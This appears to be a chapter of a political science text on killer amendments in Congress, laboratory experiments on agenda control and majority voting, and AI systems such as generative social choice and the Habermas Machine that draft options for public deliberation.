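In *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) studied the 76 amendments that members of Congress had identified as killers in the two Congresses from 1993 to 1996. He traced the related bills through archival sources and compared members' votes with their NOMINATE positions to see who might be voting strategically. He found very little strategic voting that he could identify, and could not attribute the defeat of any bill to an alleged killer amendment.

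Finding no successes among 76 amendments does not rule out a low success rate. If these amendments were a random sample and 4% of all such amendments killed their bills, the sample would contain no successes about one time in twenty.

Wilkerson's choice of cases could bias the result in two ways. Opponents of an amendment have a reason to call it a killer even if it is harmless, because the warning may persuade the bill's supporters to vote against it. Some of the 76 were therefore probably never dangerous. But the bill's supporters have also noticed any amendment with a reputation as a killer, and they can defeat it with sophisticated votes. The study could have missed amendments whose effect nobody foresaw.

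### Half a century of defeated bills

Finocchiaro and Jenkins instead listed the bills that the House amended and then defeated between 1953 and 2004, regardless of what anyone had said about the amendments, and narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | Measures left |
|---|---|
| Defeated in a recorded vote on final passage | 134 |
| Amended by recorded vote beforehand | 26 |
| Votes show a suitable pattern of dimensions | 20 |
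| Other tests on the map leave a killer amendment possible or likely | 8 |
| History of the bill also fits | At most 5 |

The second stage removed most of the list, because an amendment can't have killed a bill that the House never amended. At the third stage, Finocchiaro and Jenkins required both dimensions to help explain the final vote, since an amended bill should combine the old issue with the new one. They also required at least one dimension to help explain the vote on the amendment. Six measures failed these tests. In two of them, the first dimension alone explained both votes, which suggests that the amendment only made the bill stronger or weaker on the issue already in dispute.

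They then applied the two other tests that the Powell Amendment had passed: whether the map predicted the final vote better than it predicted the vote on the amendment, and whether the cutting line turned by at least 20 to 25 degrees between the two votes. A forestry bill from the 105th Congress (1997–98) shows why they needed more than one test. The House added a ban on spending money to build roads and then defeated the bill 181–201. The map predicted the final vote slightly better, which is consistent with a killer amendment, but the two cutting lines were almost parallel, so the same coalitions had apparently fought over the same issue twice.

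These tests involved some judgement. Three of the eight surviving measures did not clearly pass the test of prediction, but Finocchiaro and Jenkins kept them because the other evidence looked promising. One was a 1983 spending bill to which the House had added limits on abortion coverage. Its cutting line turned by about 90 degrees between the amendment and the final vote, three times as far as in the Powell case.

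The last stage used congressional debates and press reports from the time. A 1979 budget resolution was ruled out because reporters blamed its defeat on absences during a late-night vote and poor party discipline. A 2004 budget enforcement bill was ruled out because it had lacked the votes to pass even before the House amended it, and the amendment only required an annual report on spending. A plan for a convention centre in Washington, D.C., looked more suspicious, because the House added a local referendum on the centre in 1974 and one member claimed that some of the referendum's supporters had openly said they wanted to kill the project. But the referendum's sponsor chaired the committee responsible for the District of Columbia, so he was unlikely to want to sabotage the plan, and few voters outside Washington had much reason to care.

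### How strong are the remaining cases?

Finocchiaro and Jenkins count four new cases besides the Powell Amendment, three of which are easy to compare with it. The table's last column shows how many opponents of the amended measure would have had to switch sides for it to pass. The amendment can have been decisive only if it turned at least that many supporters against the measure.

| Year | Measure | Issue added | Final vote | Switches needed |
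|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | School construction | Segregation | 194–224 | 16 |
| 1974 | Sugar programme | Pay of field workers | 175–209 | 18 |
| 1977 | Budget targets | Defence spending | 84–320 | 119 |
| 1983 | Treasury and postal spending | Abortion | 141–259 | 60 |

The sugar bill is the most convincing of the new cases. Two amendments strengthened field workers' pay, and the chairman of the Agriculture Committee warned members not to turn the sugar programme into a social welfare programme. Conservative Republicans who had joined southern Democrats in opposing the amendments then voted against the bill, and press reports suggested the new labour provisions might have defeated it.

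The abortion amendment plausibly caused the defeat of the 1983 spending bill too. Republicans opposed the bill from the start, so it depended on Democrats, and the amendment drove away liberal Democrats who would otherwise have supported it. One member said afterwards that the bill would have passed with their votes.

The 1977 budget resolution is a much weaker example. Liberals withdrew their support because of the extra money for defence, but Republicans were unlikely to vote for a Democratic budget anyway, and the House had adopted several other amendments that increased the deficit. The defence amendment alone is unlikely to have lost the resolution 119 votes.

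The fourth new case appears to be the budget debate of 1982, though Finocchiaro and Jenkins do not list their final four. Democrats amended a Republican budget plan to move money from defence to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and this may have broken up the coalition behind the plan. But the plan was one of several competing substitutes for the main resolution, so the amendment didn't kill the resolution. The amendment that had passed the statistical tests was a similar one, made to a different substitute.

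None of these measures came to a vote without its amendment, so the new cases share the main weakness of the Powell case. Finocchiaro and Jenkins also think the sponsors of the defence and abortion amendments may have cared more about changing policy than about defeating the measures. Even if there were five killer amendments in 52 years, some may not have been successful heresthetics, because their sponsors may not have meant to kill the measure.

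### Two cases from Reconstruction

An older case has the evidence missing from the modern ones. In 1862, during the Civil War, fire destroyed the main building of the College of William and Mary in Virginia, and a House committee later blamed undisciplined Union soldiers. In December 1872 Legrand Perce, a Republican from Mississippi, asked the House to pay the college $65,000 in compensation. John Shanks, a Republican from Indiana, moved to withhold the money until the college promised to admit people of every race on equal terms.

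According to *A Disappointing Decade*, a chapter in a history of the college, Perce angrily accused Shanks of trying to defeat the bill. George Hoar of Massachusetts, another leading supporter, accepted the amendment because he felt his commitment to equal rights required it. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill 36–127. A month later it passed the original bill 111–75.

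The House had therefore preferred the amended bill to the original, the status quo to the amended bill, and the original to the status quo. The recorded votes themselves form a majority cycle, so historians don't have to guess whether the original bill could pass. The comparison is imperfect because many members missed each vote and some may have changed their minds in between. The amendment stopped the bill in the House only briefly, but the delay may still have mattered because the Senate adjourned without considering the bill.

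Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, identified this case and one other from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when Congress was rebuilding the South's governments. In the other case, Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts attached a civil rights measure to a bill that would have let more former Confederates hold public office. With Sumner's addition, the bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Later in 1872, Congress passed an amnesty without the civil rights measure.

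Jenkins and Munger explain such successes by pressure from constituents, as in the Powell case, and this explanation fits Hoar well. He could not easily have voted against equal admission and then told Massachusetts voters he had done it to help a college in Virginia.

Race was the issue in all the earlier cases, including the disputed Wilmot Proviso and DePew amendment. The newer possible cases concern wages, defence, Medicare and abortion. If even some of these are genuine, adding an issue other than race can change a result, provided the issue is as prominent, simple and divisive as race was.

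Jenkins and Munger also expected the sponsor to come from a discontented part of the majority party, since party leaders can usually keep the minority's amendments off the floor. Shanks and Powell both fit this description. But Christopher Smith, who proposed the abortion amendment in 1983, was a Republican in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Bills and amendments that never reach a vote

The number of candidates that Finocchiaro and Jenkins found depends heavily on House rules. Their 26 measures, which the House amended and then defeated, fall into three periods.

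| Period | Length | Measures amended and then defeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–70 | 18 years | 1 |
| 1971–84 | 14 years | 17 |
| 1985–2004 | 20 years | 8 |

Before the early 1970s, the House did not record individual votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which it debates most important bills. Researchers therefore have no roll calls for amendments that passed only there. The lack of records also protected members, because voters couldn't check how their representatives had voted. When the House made recorded votes easier to obtain, recorded votes on amendments rose sharply, and killer amendments became easier to detect and harder for members to vote against.

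From the 1980s, House leaders increasingly used *special rules*, which set the terms of debate for a bill and can limit or forbid amendments. All the likely killer amendments that Finocchiaro and Jenkins found date from before the mid-1980s, and their list of 26 bills that met the minimum conditions for a killer amendment includes none from the four years that Wilkerson studied. His finding therefore comes from a period without such bills and may not apply to the 1970s.

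The Senate majority leader can block amendments in a different way, by "filling the tree", which means using up the available places for amendments with the leader's own. Madonna and Kosar (2018), in *Could the Modern Senate Manage an Open-Amendment Process?*, recount that Mitch McConnell promised to end this practice when he became majority leader in 2015, after critics inside and outside the Senate had called it undemocratic.

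Leaders who block amendments presumably think them harmful, but sometimes they only want to spare their members embarrassing votes, so a blocked amendment is not necessarily a killer amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that threats could also work in several other ways that their data would not show. Leaders may never schedule a bill that they expect someone to sabotage, or they may offer that person something to stay quiet. A committee can also write a divisive issue into a bill before any vote.

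Their search also leaves out the Senate and one of the House minority's best opportunities, the *motion to recommit*. This motion sends a bill back to committee, and for many years it could include instructions that in effect amended the bill just before the final vote. The Democratic majority banned such instructions in January 2021.

A count of killer amendments also can't measure heresthetics as a whole, because a new issue can help a proposal pass as well as defeat one. The electoral college won at the Constitutional Convention after its supporters changed what the delegates were choosing between, and a search for defeated bills would miss such a case.

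These omissions make five a poor estimate of how often new issues affect legislation. Hidden successes aren't necessarily common, however, since an unscheduled bill may simply have been unpopular. The best evidence would come from private records made before a vote, such as the whip count for the school construction bill, but few researchers have had such records.

### Raising an issue for the next election

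An amendment can help the losing side even if it fails. In the 1950s, about one in ten recorded amendment votes in the House defeated an amendment that most of the minority party supported. By 2015–16, more than half did. Many of these amendments had little chance of becoming law, but they forced members of the majority to take positions that their opponents could use in the next campaign. On this view, the minority offers such amendments more to win House seats than to change the bill.

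Parties can also spend years on an issue before they gain anything from it. The political scientists Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt use the term *issue entrepreneurship* for taking up an issue that established parties have neglected and adopting a position far from theirs. They looked at how much each European party emphasised European integration and how far its position was from the average. Parties outside government were more likely to use the strategy, as Riker's theory about losers would predict.

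The UK Independence Party, founded in 1993 to take Britain out of the European Union, won only one seat in the 2015 general election, with about an eighth of the vote. But its growing support had put pressure on the Conservatives, who were divided over Europe and had promised a referendum. In that referendum, held in 2016, voters chose to leave. The party had helped bring about a separate vote on an issue that general elections had bundled with many others.

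This success is hard to credit to heresthetics alone. Preferences can stay fixed during an afternoon's debate in Congress, but over 23 years voters hear new arguments, live through new events and change their minds. Many Conservative politicians also wanted a referendum for their own reasons. A fair success rate for issue entrepreneurs would have to include parties that campaigned for years on issues that never caught on, and many of those parties were too small for researchers to include in their surveys.

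## Laboratory experiments on agendas and majority voting

Historians of Congress can rarely be sure how legislators ranked the possible outcomes, but experimenters can assign the rankings themselves. They tell each volunteer how much money each possible decision will earn them, put the volunteers in a committee and let them vote. The experimenters then know whether a Condorcet winner exists, and they can change the agenda while keeping everything else the same. One of the earliest such studies arose from a real decision about aeroplanes.

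### The flying club

Charles Plott, the economist who had worked out when a plan is unbeaten, and his colleague Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet. According to Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still had strong and conflicting opinions. They were to meet once and decide by majority vote.

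The club asked the two men to devise an orderly voting procedure, and they devised one that would lead to the fleet they favored. They knew roughly what other members preferred from earlier meetings and personal acquaintance, so they predicted how members would vote at each stage and arranged the questions accordingly. The club chose the fleet the two men wanted. According to Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, a different fleet was the Condorcet winner, so a majority would have preferred it to the one the club bought.

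Levine and Plott chose their target before the meeting, so their intentions are known, whereas historians must guess at those of Gouverneur Morris or Chauncey DePew. But this was only one decision, and the members' preferences are less certain than those of paid volunteers, because Levine and Plott got fuller information about them only from a questionnaire sent afterwards. They ran laboratory experiments to find out whether they had just been lucky.

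### Voting on groups of options

Their method relied on votes between groups of options. Palfrey illustrates this with five diners choosing a restaurant, which can be cheap or expensive and Italian or American. Suppose the diners have these preferences.

| Diners | Like best | Second | Third | Like least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Expensive Italian | Cheap Italian | Expensive American | Cheap American |
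| 3 | Expensive American | Cheap Italian | Expensive Italian | Cheap American |
| 4 and 5 | Cheap Italian | Expensive Italian | Expensive American | Cheap American |

Cheap Italian is the Condorcet winner. If the diners vote on the cuisine first, Italian wins 4–1, and then cheap beats expensive 3–2. If they vote on the price first, diners 1, 2 and 3 choose "expensive" because their favourite restaurants are expensive. Italian then wins 4–1, and the group ends up at the expensive Italian restaurant, although three of the five would prefer the cheap one. Diner 3 could have prevented this by voting for "cheap", but only if she had realised that the others would then choose Italian.

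Plott and Levine assumed that people who can't foresee later votes use one of three rules to choose between groups of options. Some vote for the group that contains their favourite option, some vote against the group that contains their least favourite, and others vote for the group that is better on average. Plott and Levine ran pilot experiments to estimate how common each rule was, then used those estimates to design new agendas.

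Each committee in the main series had 21 members and five options. Option A was the Condorcet winner, E lost to every other option, and B, C and D formed a majority cycle. If all members had known one another's preferences and anticipated later votes, A would have won under every agenda. Plott and Levine designed most of the agendas to produce a different winner, and their predictions generally held for all but one of them. They concluded from the results that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental".

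The exception, a committee that chose A, was also the only one whose members could hold a straw vote on the later stages before casting their real votes. Members of the other committees knew only their own payoffs. They could discuss the options, but the experimenters did not let them reveal exact payoffs, make threats or offer each other money. Palfrey therefore regards the experiments as a study of how people vote when they know almost nothing about one another, and not as evidence against sophisticated voting. This is only one committee, but its choice suggests that a straw vote is an easy defence against agenda manipulation. Party whips in Congress already do something similar when they count votes in advance.

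### A killer amendment in the laboratory

*Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (Eckel and Holt, 1989) used a simpler agenda with two votes. Nine people chose between A and C, and then between the winner and B. They had the following preferences.

| Members | Like best | Second | Like least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | C | B |
| Three | C | B | A |
| Three | B | A | C |

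The three rankings match those of Ana, Ben and Dov on the library committee if C is a bill, A the amended bill and B the status quo. Sincere voting therefore leads to B, but the three members with Ana's ranking can get C instead by voting for it in the first round.

Across eight sessions, 24 people were in Ana's position, and none of them voted that way in the first meeting. Each committee then met nine more times. In some sessions, members kept the same preferences until the committee reached C. Preferences stayed the same for two or more meetings in ten runs, and the committee learned to choose C in all ten, whether or not members knew how many people held each ranking. When Eckel and Holt reassigned the preferences before every meeting, C won only in sessions where members knew these numbers, and fewer people voted strategically.

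A killer amendment can therefore work very well on beginners and stop working once they have seen the result a few times. Members of Congress are experienced, but a new issue may still put them in an unfamiliar situation. The volunteers also had no constituents to displease, so they could freely avoid the trap once they understood it.

Voters find it harder to work out where more complicated agendas lead. Palfrey describes an experiment by Herzberg and Wilson in which one person voted alongside four computers. The person knew the computers' preferences and that they would always vote sincerely, so could work out every later vote. With four, six or eight options, committees still reached the sincere outcome more often than the sophisticated one. The volunteers could practise, but each voted for money only once.

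### Choosing a point in two dimensions

Other experimenters tested what happens without an agenda setter. In Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), 65 committees of five chose a point on a grid drawn on a blackboard. The two dimensions had no names, so that volunteers would not bring in their political opinions. Each volunteer had an ideal point that paid the most and a chart showing how the payment fell with distance from it.

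A committee started at a point where everyone's payoff was low. Any member could propose another point, which became the new status quo if a majority voted for it. This continued until a majority voted to adjourn. The experimenters then paid everyone according to the last point adopted.

In the first two series of Fiorina and Plott's experiments, there was a Condorcet winner. Only seven of 40 committees in the first series and three of ten in the second chose it exactly, but most of the others chose a point nearby. In the second series, the Condorcet winner was at (61,69) and the average decision was (60,72). Fiorina and Plott compared 16 theories, and the Condorcet winner predicted the committees' decisions best. Decisions were more scattered when the payments were small.

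For the third series, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that no Condorcet winner existed. McKelvey had recently proved that a chain of majority votes could then lead to almost any outcome. The committees' decisions nevertheless clustered much as before, and varied less than half as much as those of the low-paid committees in the first series.

This is consistent with Feld and colleagues' results. After such a small shift, the yolk is also small, so moving far from the middle would take many votes, and nobody on these committees could make a long series of proposals.

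Committees' choices also clustered around a Condorcet winner under many changes to the procedure. Palfrey reports that Plott found the same pattern in committees of 23 to 45 members, so it is not limited to groups of five. Repeated decisions, however, weakened the pattern. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) took two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott's 1978 study and had the same committees make many decisions. Their choices gradually moved away from the Condorcet winner. As in the 1978 study, whether a Condorcet winner existed made no noticeable difference.

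In a later experiment, Sauermann (2020) varied how strongly members' preferences conflicted. Decisions were less stable when conflict was greater, again regardless of whether a Condorcet winner existed. This suggests that someone who wants to upset a settlement should look for an issue that divides people sharply, and that removing the Condorcet winner isn't enough.

### Why decisions stay near the middle

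One explanation is that committees choose from the uncovered set, the plans that can beat any rival either directly or through one other plan. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues tested this on the classic experiments in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (2006), and Palfrey reports that a large percentage of the decisions fell inside the set. For *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008), they ran new experiments with groups of five at computers and groups of 35 using paper. The decisions were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when the experimenters changed the preferences. Committees did not always settle on one plan, but Bianco and colleagues found that this instability stayed within the set.

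These results are less impressive than they sound, because without a Condorcet winner the uncovered set can include a large share of the reasonable plans. When there is a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set is that single point, and only ten of Fiorina and Plott's 50 committees chose it exactly.

Plans in the middle also tend to pay everyone a similar amount, so committees may choose them because they seem fair. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, separated the two explanations by changing which plans paid members equally while keeping the uncovered set fixed. The set contained 94% of decisions when the equal plans lay inside it, but only 4% when they lay outside.

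This is strong evidence that fairness, rather than strategic calculation, kept those committees in the middle. It also weakens the experimenters' main advantage, because a volunteer who will give up a dollar to avoid cheating a colleague doesn't have quite the preferences that the payment chart assigned. The uncovered set that researchers calculate from the charts may therefore differ from the one based on members' real preferences.

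People may also ignore small gains. Eavey and Miller gave three-person committees a fair option and a different option that was stable under majority rule. Eight of ten committees chose the fair one. But Palfrey also describes work by Salant and Goodstein showing that a concern for fairness isn't needed to explain this. They assumed that members will overturn a decision only if each member of some majority gains more than a certain amount. They estimated that amount in their own experiment and applied it to Eavey and Miller's, where it made exactly two options stable, the fair one and the one that majority rule predicted. The same assumption explains why decisions clustered more tightly in Fiorina and Plott's better-paid committees, since larger payments increase the gain from the same move.

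A heresthetician has reason to worry about either explanation, because many volunteers would not vote for the slight gains on which McKelvey's chains depend.

### How much a chair can gain

Giving one member control of the proposals changes the result. Kormendi and Plott used preferences from Fiorina and Plott's study but gave one of the five members sole power to make proposals or let others make them. In theory, decisions should then fall on the line between the original Condorcet winner and that member's ideal point. The decisions fell close to this line, and when the experimenters gave the power to a different member, they moved to the new line.

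A chair can gain even more if rejecting her proposal would leave everyone with a bad outcome. If rejection would leave Farah, Gil and Hana with no road budget, a chair who wants to spend as much as possible can propose almost 10 million, nearly twice Gil's ideal, and Gil and Hana will vote for it.

Eavey and Miller tested this kind of offer in another experiment. The chairs did better than they would have done under an open agenda, but they asked for much less than the theory allowed and left the other members with much more. Chairs who could make another offer after a rejection did no better or worse than those who had only one. Palfrey compares the results to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In both experiments, a proposer who asks for more runs a greater risk of refusal. Members of Eavey and Miller's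 committees could also argue and haggle, which gave the voters a chance to organise against the chair.

A concern for fairness doesn't always stop a proposer from leaving out the minority. In an experiment that McKelvey published in 1991, groups of three chose among four options. Three of the options formed a majority cycle, and the fourth paid everyone the same. The experimenter picked a member at random to make a proposal, and the group voted on it. If it failed, the experimenter again picked a proposer at random. More than 95% of the groups' decisions paid members unequally. Formal proposals and votes may make it easier to leave somebody out than open discussion does.

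The right to amend a proposal also limits what a proposer can take. Fréchette and colleagues had groups of five divide a sum of money. In theory, the proposer should get 68% if the others can only accept or reject the offer, but 52% if another member may propose a substitute. Proposers took less than these shares under both rules. They took more when nobody could offer a substitute, and this difference widened as they gained experience.

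None of these experiments reproduces the real-time agenda control that Ali and colleagues analysed, with a single setter and a known last round. Voters in that model work backwards from the end, but Palfrey notes that people in many multi-stage experiments fail to do this, although they often improve with practice. The setter can also succeed when nobody looks ahead, so the main open question is what happens when voters are learning to look ahead at different speeds, as Eckel and Holt's were.

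### Changing the number of issues

The experiments come closer to testing splitting and bundling than to testing the addition of an issue. Palfrey reports that Cohen and colleagues ran more experiments with agendas that divided the question, as in the restaurant example, and that their results mostly matched Plott and Levine's. When McKelvey and Ordeshook let committees change only one dimension at a time, decisions still clustered around the Condorcet winner. Splitting the question therefore mattered a lot when members voted on groups of options without knowing one another's preferences, but little when they could keep making proposals until most of them were satisfied.

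*Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on which public projects to fund. Different agendas lead them into a voting cycle and spending more than the projects justify. Holt and Anderson designed the exercise to teach how this happens, so it can't show how often it happens elsewhere.

In all these studies, the experimenters decided what the issues were before anyone voted. Fiorina and Plott's volunteers had two dimensions throughout, and a losing member could propose a new point but not a third dimension. A fairly simple experiment could change that by assigning payoffs on a third issue and letting the losing side decide whether to raise it. Testing the invention of an issue nobody had thought of would be much harder, because the experimenters would have to write its payoffs on the charts in advance.

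## AI systems that write the options people choose from

Experimenters write the options for laboratory committees, and politicians and their staff write them for legislatures. An *AI option generator* is an AI system that drafts proposals or statements for people to choose from. Most use a large language model, a program that can answer questions and write prose after being trained on vast amounts of text. Researchers built the best-documented generators to represent people fairly or to help them agree, and public bodies have begun to use related tools.

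### Generative social choice

The 2016 British referendum on European Union membership offered voters only two options, to remain or to leave. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that an intermediate arrangement, which voters could not choose, might have had much more support. A language model can write any number of intermediate options, but nobody can ask every voter about all of them, so the model also has to predict what people would think of options they have never seen.

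Fish and colleagues applied this idea to condensing many people's written opinions into a short list of statements, called a *slate*. Their method puts two kinds of question to the model:

- A *discriminative query* names a person and a statement. The answer is a prediction of how highly that person would rate the statement.
- A *generative query* names a group and a number r. The answer is a new statement, written so that the r-th highest rating it gets within the group is as high as possible.

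Suppose six residents have written to the town library about Sunday opening, and a model could write any of three statements. The residents would rate the statements from 0 to 6 as follows.

| Resident | Open on Sundays | Stay closed on Sundays | Weigh the costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

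If r is 6, only the lowest rating counts, and the query returns the bland third statement because nobody rates it below 3. If r is 3, it returns "open on Sundays", which three people rate 5 or higher.

To produce a slate of k statements for n people, the algorithm sets r to n/k, which is 3 for six residents and a slate of two. It requests the best statement for the whole group, adds the result, "open on Sundays", to the slate, and removes the three residents who would rate it highest. It then repeats the process for the remaining three, which adds "stay closed on Sundays". The slate therefore includes both sides of the town's disagreement rather than a single statement that nobody much likes.

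Fish and colleagues proved that this method satisfies a condition they call *balanced justified representation*. For n people and a slate of k statements, there must be a way to assign each person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement (give or take one). If at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at a certain level or higher, at least one person in that group must be assigned a statement that he or she rates at that level or higher.

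The proof starts by assuming that such a group exists and that all its members end up with something worse. When the algorithm removed the first of them, the whole group was still present, so the query could have returned the statement they all liked. The statement it did return must therefore have scored at least as well. The algorithm removes only the people who rate the new statement highest, so the first member removed must have rated it at the required level, which contradicts the assumption.

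The condition guarantees a good statement to only one member of a neglected group, and nothing to a group smaller than n/k. On a slate of five, that cutoff is 20% of people, so a view held by 15% has no guaranteed place.

The proof also assumes that the model answers every query perfectly, and that a single query can include everyone's opinions. Fish and colleagues showed that smaller queries can fail in contrived cases. But if people's preferences have some structure, random samples are enough, and the sample need not grow with the population. A national consultation could therefore use the method in principle.

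### How well the method has worked

The first pilot surveyed Americans on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. In August 2024 Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the queries. A hundred US residents explained their views in writing and rated five example statements. The researchers then hid one of each person's ratings and had the model predict it. On a scale from 0 to 6, the predictions were off by 0.93 on average. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time.

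When writing statements, GPT-4o produced good compromises for people who already agreed, but it was bad at working out who agreed with whom. So the researchers used a separate program to find groups of like-minded people, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

The final slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. Another hundred people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned twenty people to each statement so as to maximise the average rating. Eighty-four said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But when GPT-4o read everyone's answers and wrote five statements in one go, 78 people said the same of theirs. Much of the success therefore came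 from offering five varied statements and matching people to them, and the algorithm's contribution was modest.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) published a successor under the same main title. Their system, PROSE, works from ordinary comments instead of a detailed survey. The user sets the total number of words, and the system decides how many statements to write and how long each should be. The researchers also proved a weaker guarantee that holds even when the system makes mistakes. If predicted ratings are wrong by at most β points, and new statements fall short of the target rating by at most δ points, then a group's best-served member may end up as much as 2β + δ points below what the group could have had. Other writing errors increase how large a group must be for the guarantee to protect it at all.

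This is a useful advance, but β is the largest error, not the average one. The average error in the abortion study was nearly one point, so some predictions must have been off by more, and a guarantee that allows a loss of several points on a short scale is weak.

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with several simpler methods, including GPT-4o given all the comments and GPT-4o given only the topic. The table shows the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements represented them.

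| Comments | People | PROSE | GPT-4o with the comments | GPT-4o with only the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, balanced ratings | 80 | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, uneven ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 80 | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 41 | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE had the highest average score every time. But on the obesity drug, a model given none of the reviews scored nearly as high, and higher than the same model given all of them. The scores also came from GPT-4o, prompted differently, rather than from the people who had written the comments. The results therefore show that PROSE does well on a model's estimate of what people want, which is weaker evidence than the ratings in the abortion study.

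### The Habermas Machine

A slate can contain opposing statements, but the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, looks for a single statement that a whole group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain with 5,734 participants, most in groups of about five.

Each participant privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then simulates an election with the predicted rankings and shows the participants the top statements. The participants rank those themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, which the participants also rank.

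According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system, the simulated election did more than any other part, including the drafting, to produce statements that people endorsed. The election's voting rule also blocks a simple form of manipulation, in which someone adds near-copies of a statement to split its support.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine beats experienced mediators. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

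Participants' own positions also moved closer together. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Nothing similar happened when people only read one another's opinions. This part of the effect is persuasion, not heresthetics, because people changed their minds. Choosing which statements people rank is closer to agenda setting.

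Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. Opinion nevertheless moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts.

The same team repeated the study with a representative sample of 200 people, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023 as a virtual citizens' assembly. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

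### What critics dispute

Much of the criticism concerns the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built for this goal misreads Habermas, who did not think discussion should aim at consensus. People who argue in person may also learn to trust one another, which they can't do by sending paragraphs to a machine. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary from Communications of the ACM, argues for similar reasons that AI should support the human side of deliberation. Willingness to take part is also a practical problem. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it.

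A more technical objection, made in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), is that models predict people's preferences poorly, especially on contested topics, where predictions would be most valuable. Abortion is highly contested, yet GPT-4o predicted participants' ratings of statements about it fairly well. But the model was given at least 124 words that each participant had written about their views, along with their ratings of four other statements. A model given only someone's age and party would probably do worse.

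Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that there is a single collective will for any system to find. Designers have to decide what counts as representative, and different decisions produce different summaries of the same people's views. They therefore recommend using the results to guide public debate, never as a binding decision. Their argument is close to Riker's complaint about voting, but their conclusion is milder.

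### Public use in 2025 and 2026

Governments have mostly used AI to sort what people write, rather than to write the options people choose from. A US federal agency that proposes a regulation must invite public comments and answer the significant ones before it issues the final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) reports that at least seven federal agencies use AI to help analyse these comments.

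Sorting comments can still affect the options, because commenters sometimes supply them. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the provisions that agencies later changed or added. The agencies had taken wording directly from about 11% of the comments matched to changed provisions and 26% of those matched to new ones. If a summary leaves out a comment, officials may never consider the alternative its writer proposed.

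In 2025, British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials wrote the questions and checked the themes that the tool found.

Online platforms give the public more control over the list of options. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes Polis and Remesh, where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Taiwan has used Polis in making national policy, and the United Nations has used Remesh in peacebuilding. In 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green used Polis to discuss the area's future. Residents wrote the options, and the organisers then used a Google AI tool to group and summarise the results.

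A few lawmakers have gone further and let AI draft the law itself. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it from his short prompt. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to existing ones. As in ordinary drafting, officials would give the instructions, and outsiders would usually see only the version the government put forward.

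The arrangements differ most in who can add an option.

| System | Who sets the question or prompt | Who can add an option | What happens to rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative social choice | Researchers | Only the model, using people's answers | Participants do not see them |
| Habermas Machine | Researchers | Only the model, though participants can criticise a draft | Participants see only the few that reach their ballot |
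| Polis | Organisers | Any participant, subject to moderation | Unpopular statements stay in the published results |
| US rulemaking | The agency | Anyone, by commenting | Comments are normally public, and the agency must answer significant ones |
| Bill drafted with AI | The sponsor | Other legislators, if the rules allow amendments | Earlier drafts usually stay private |

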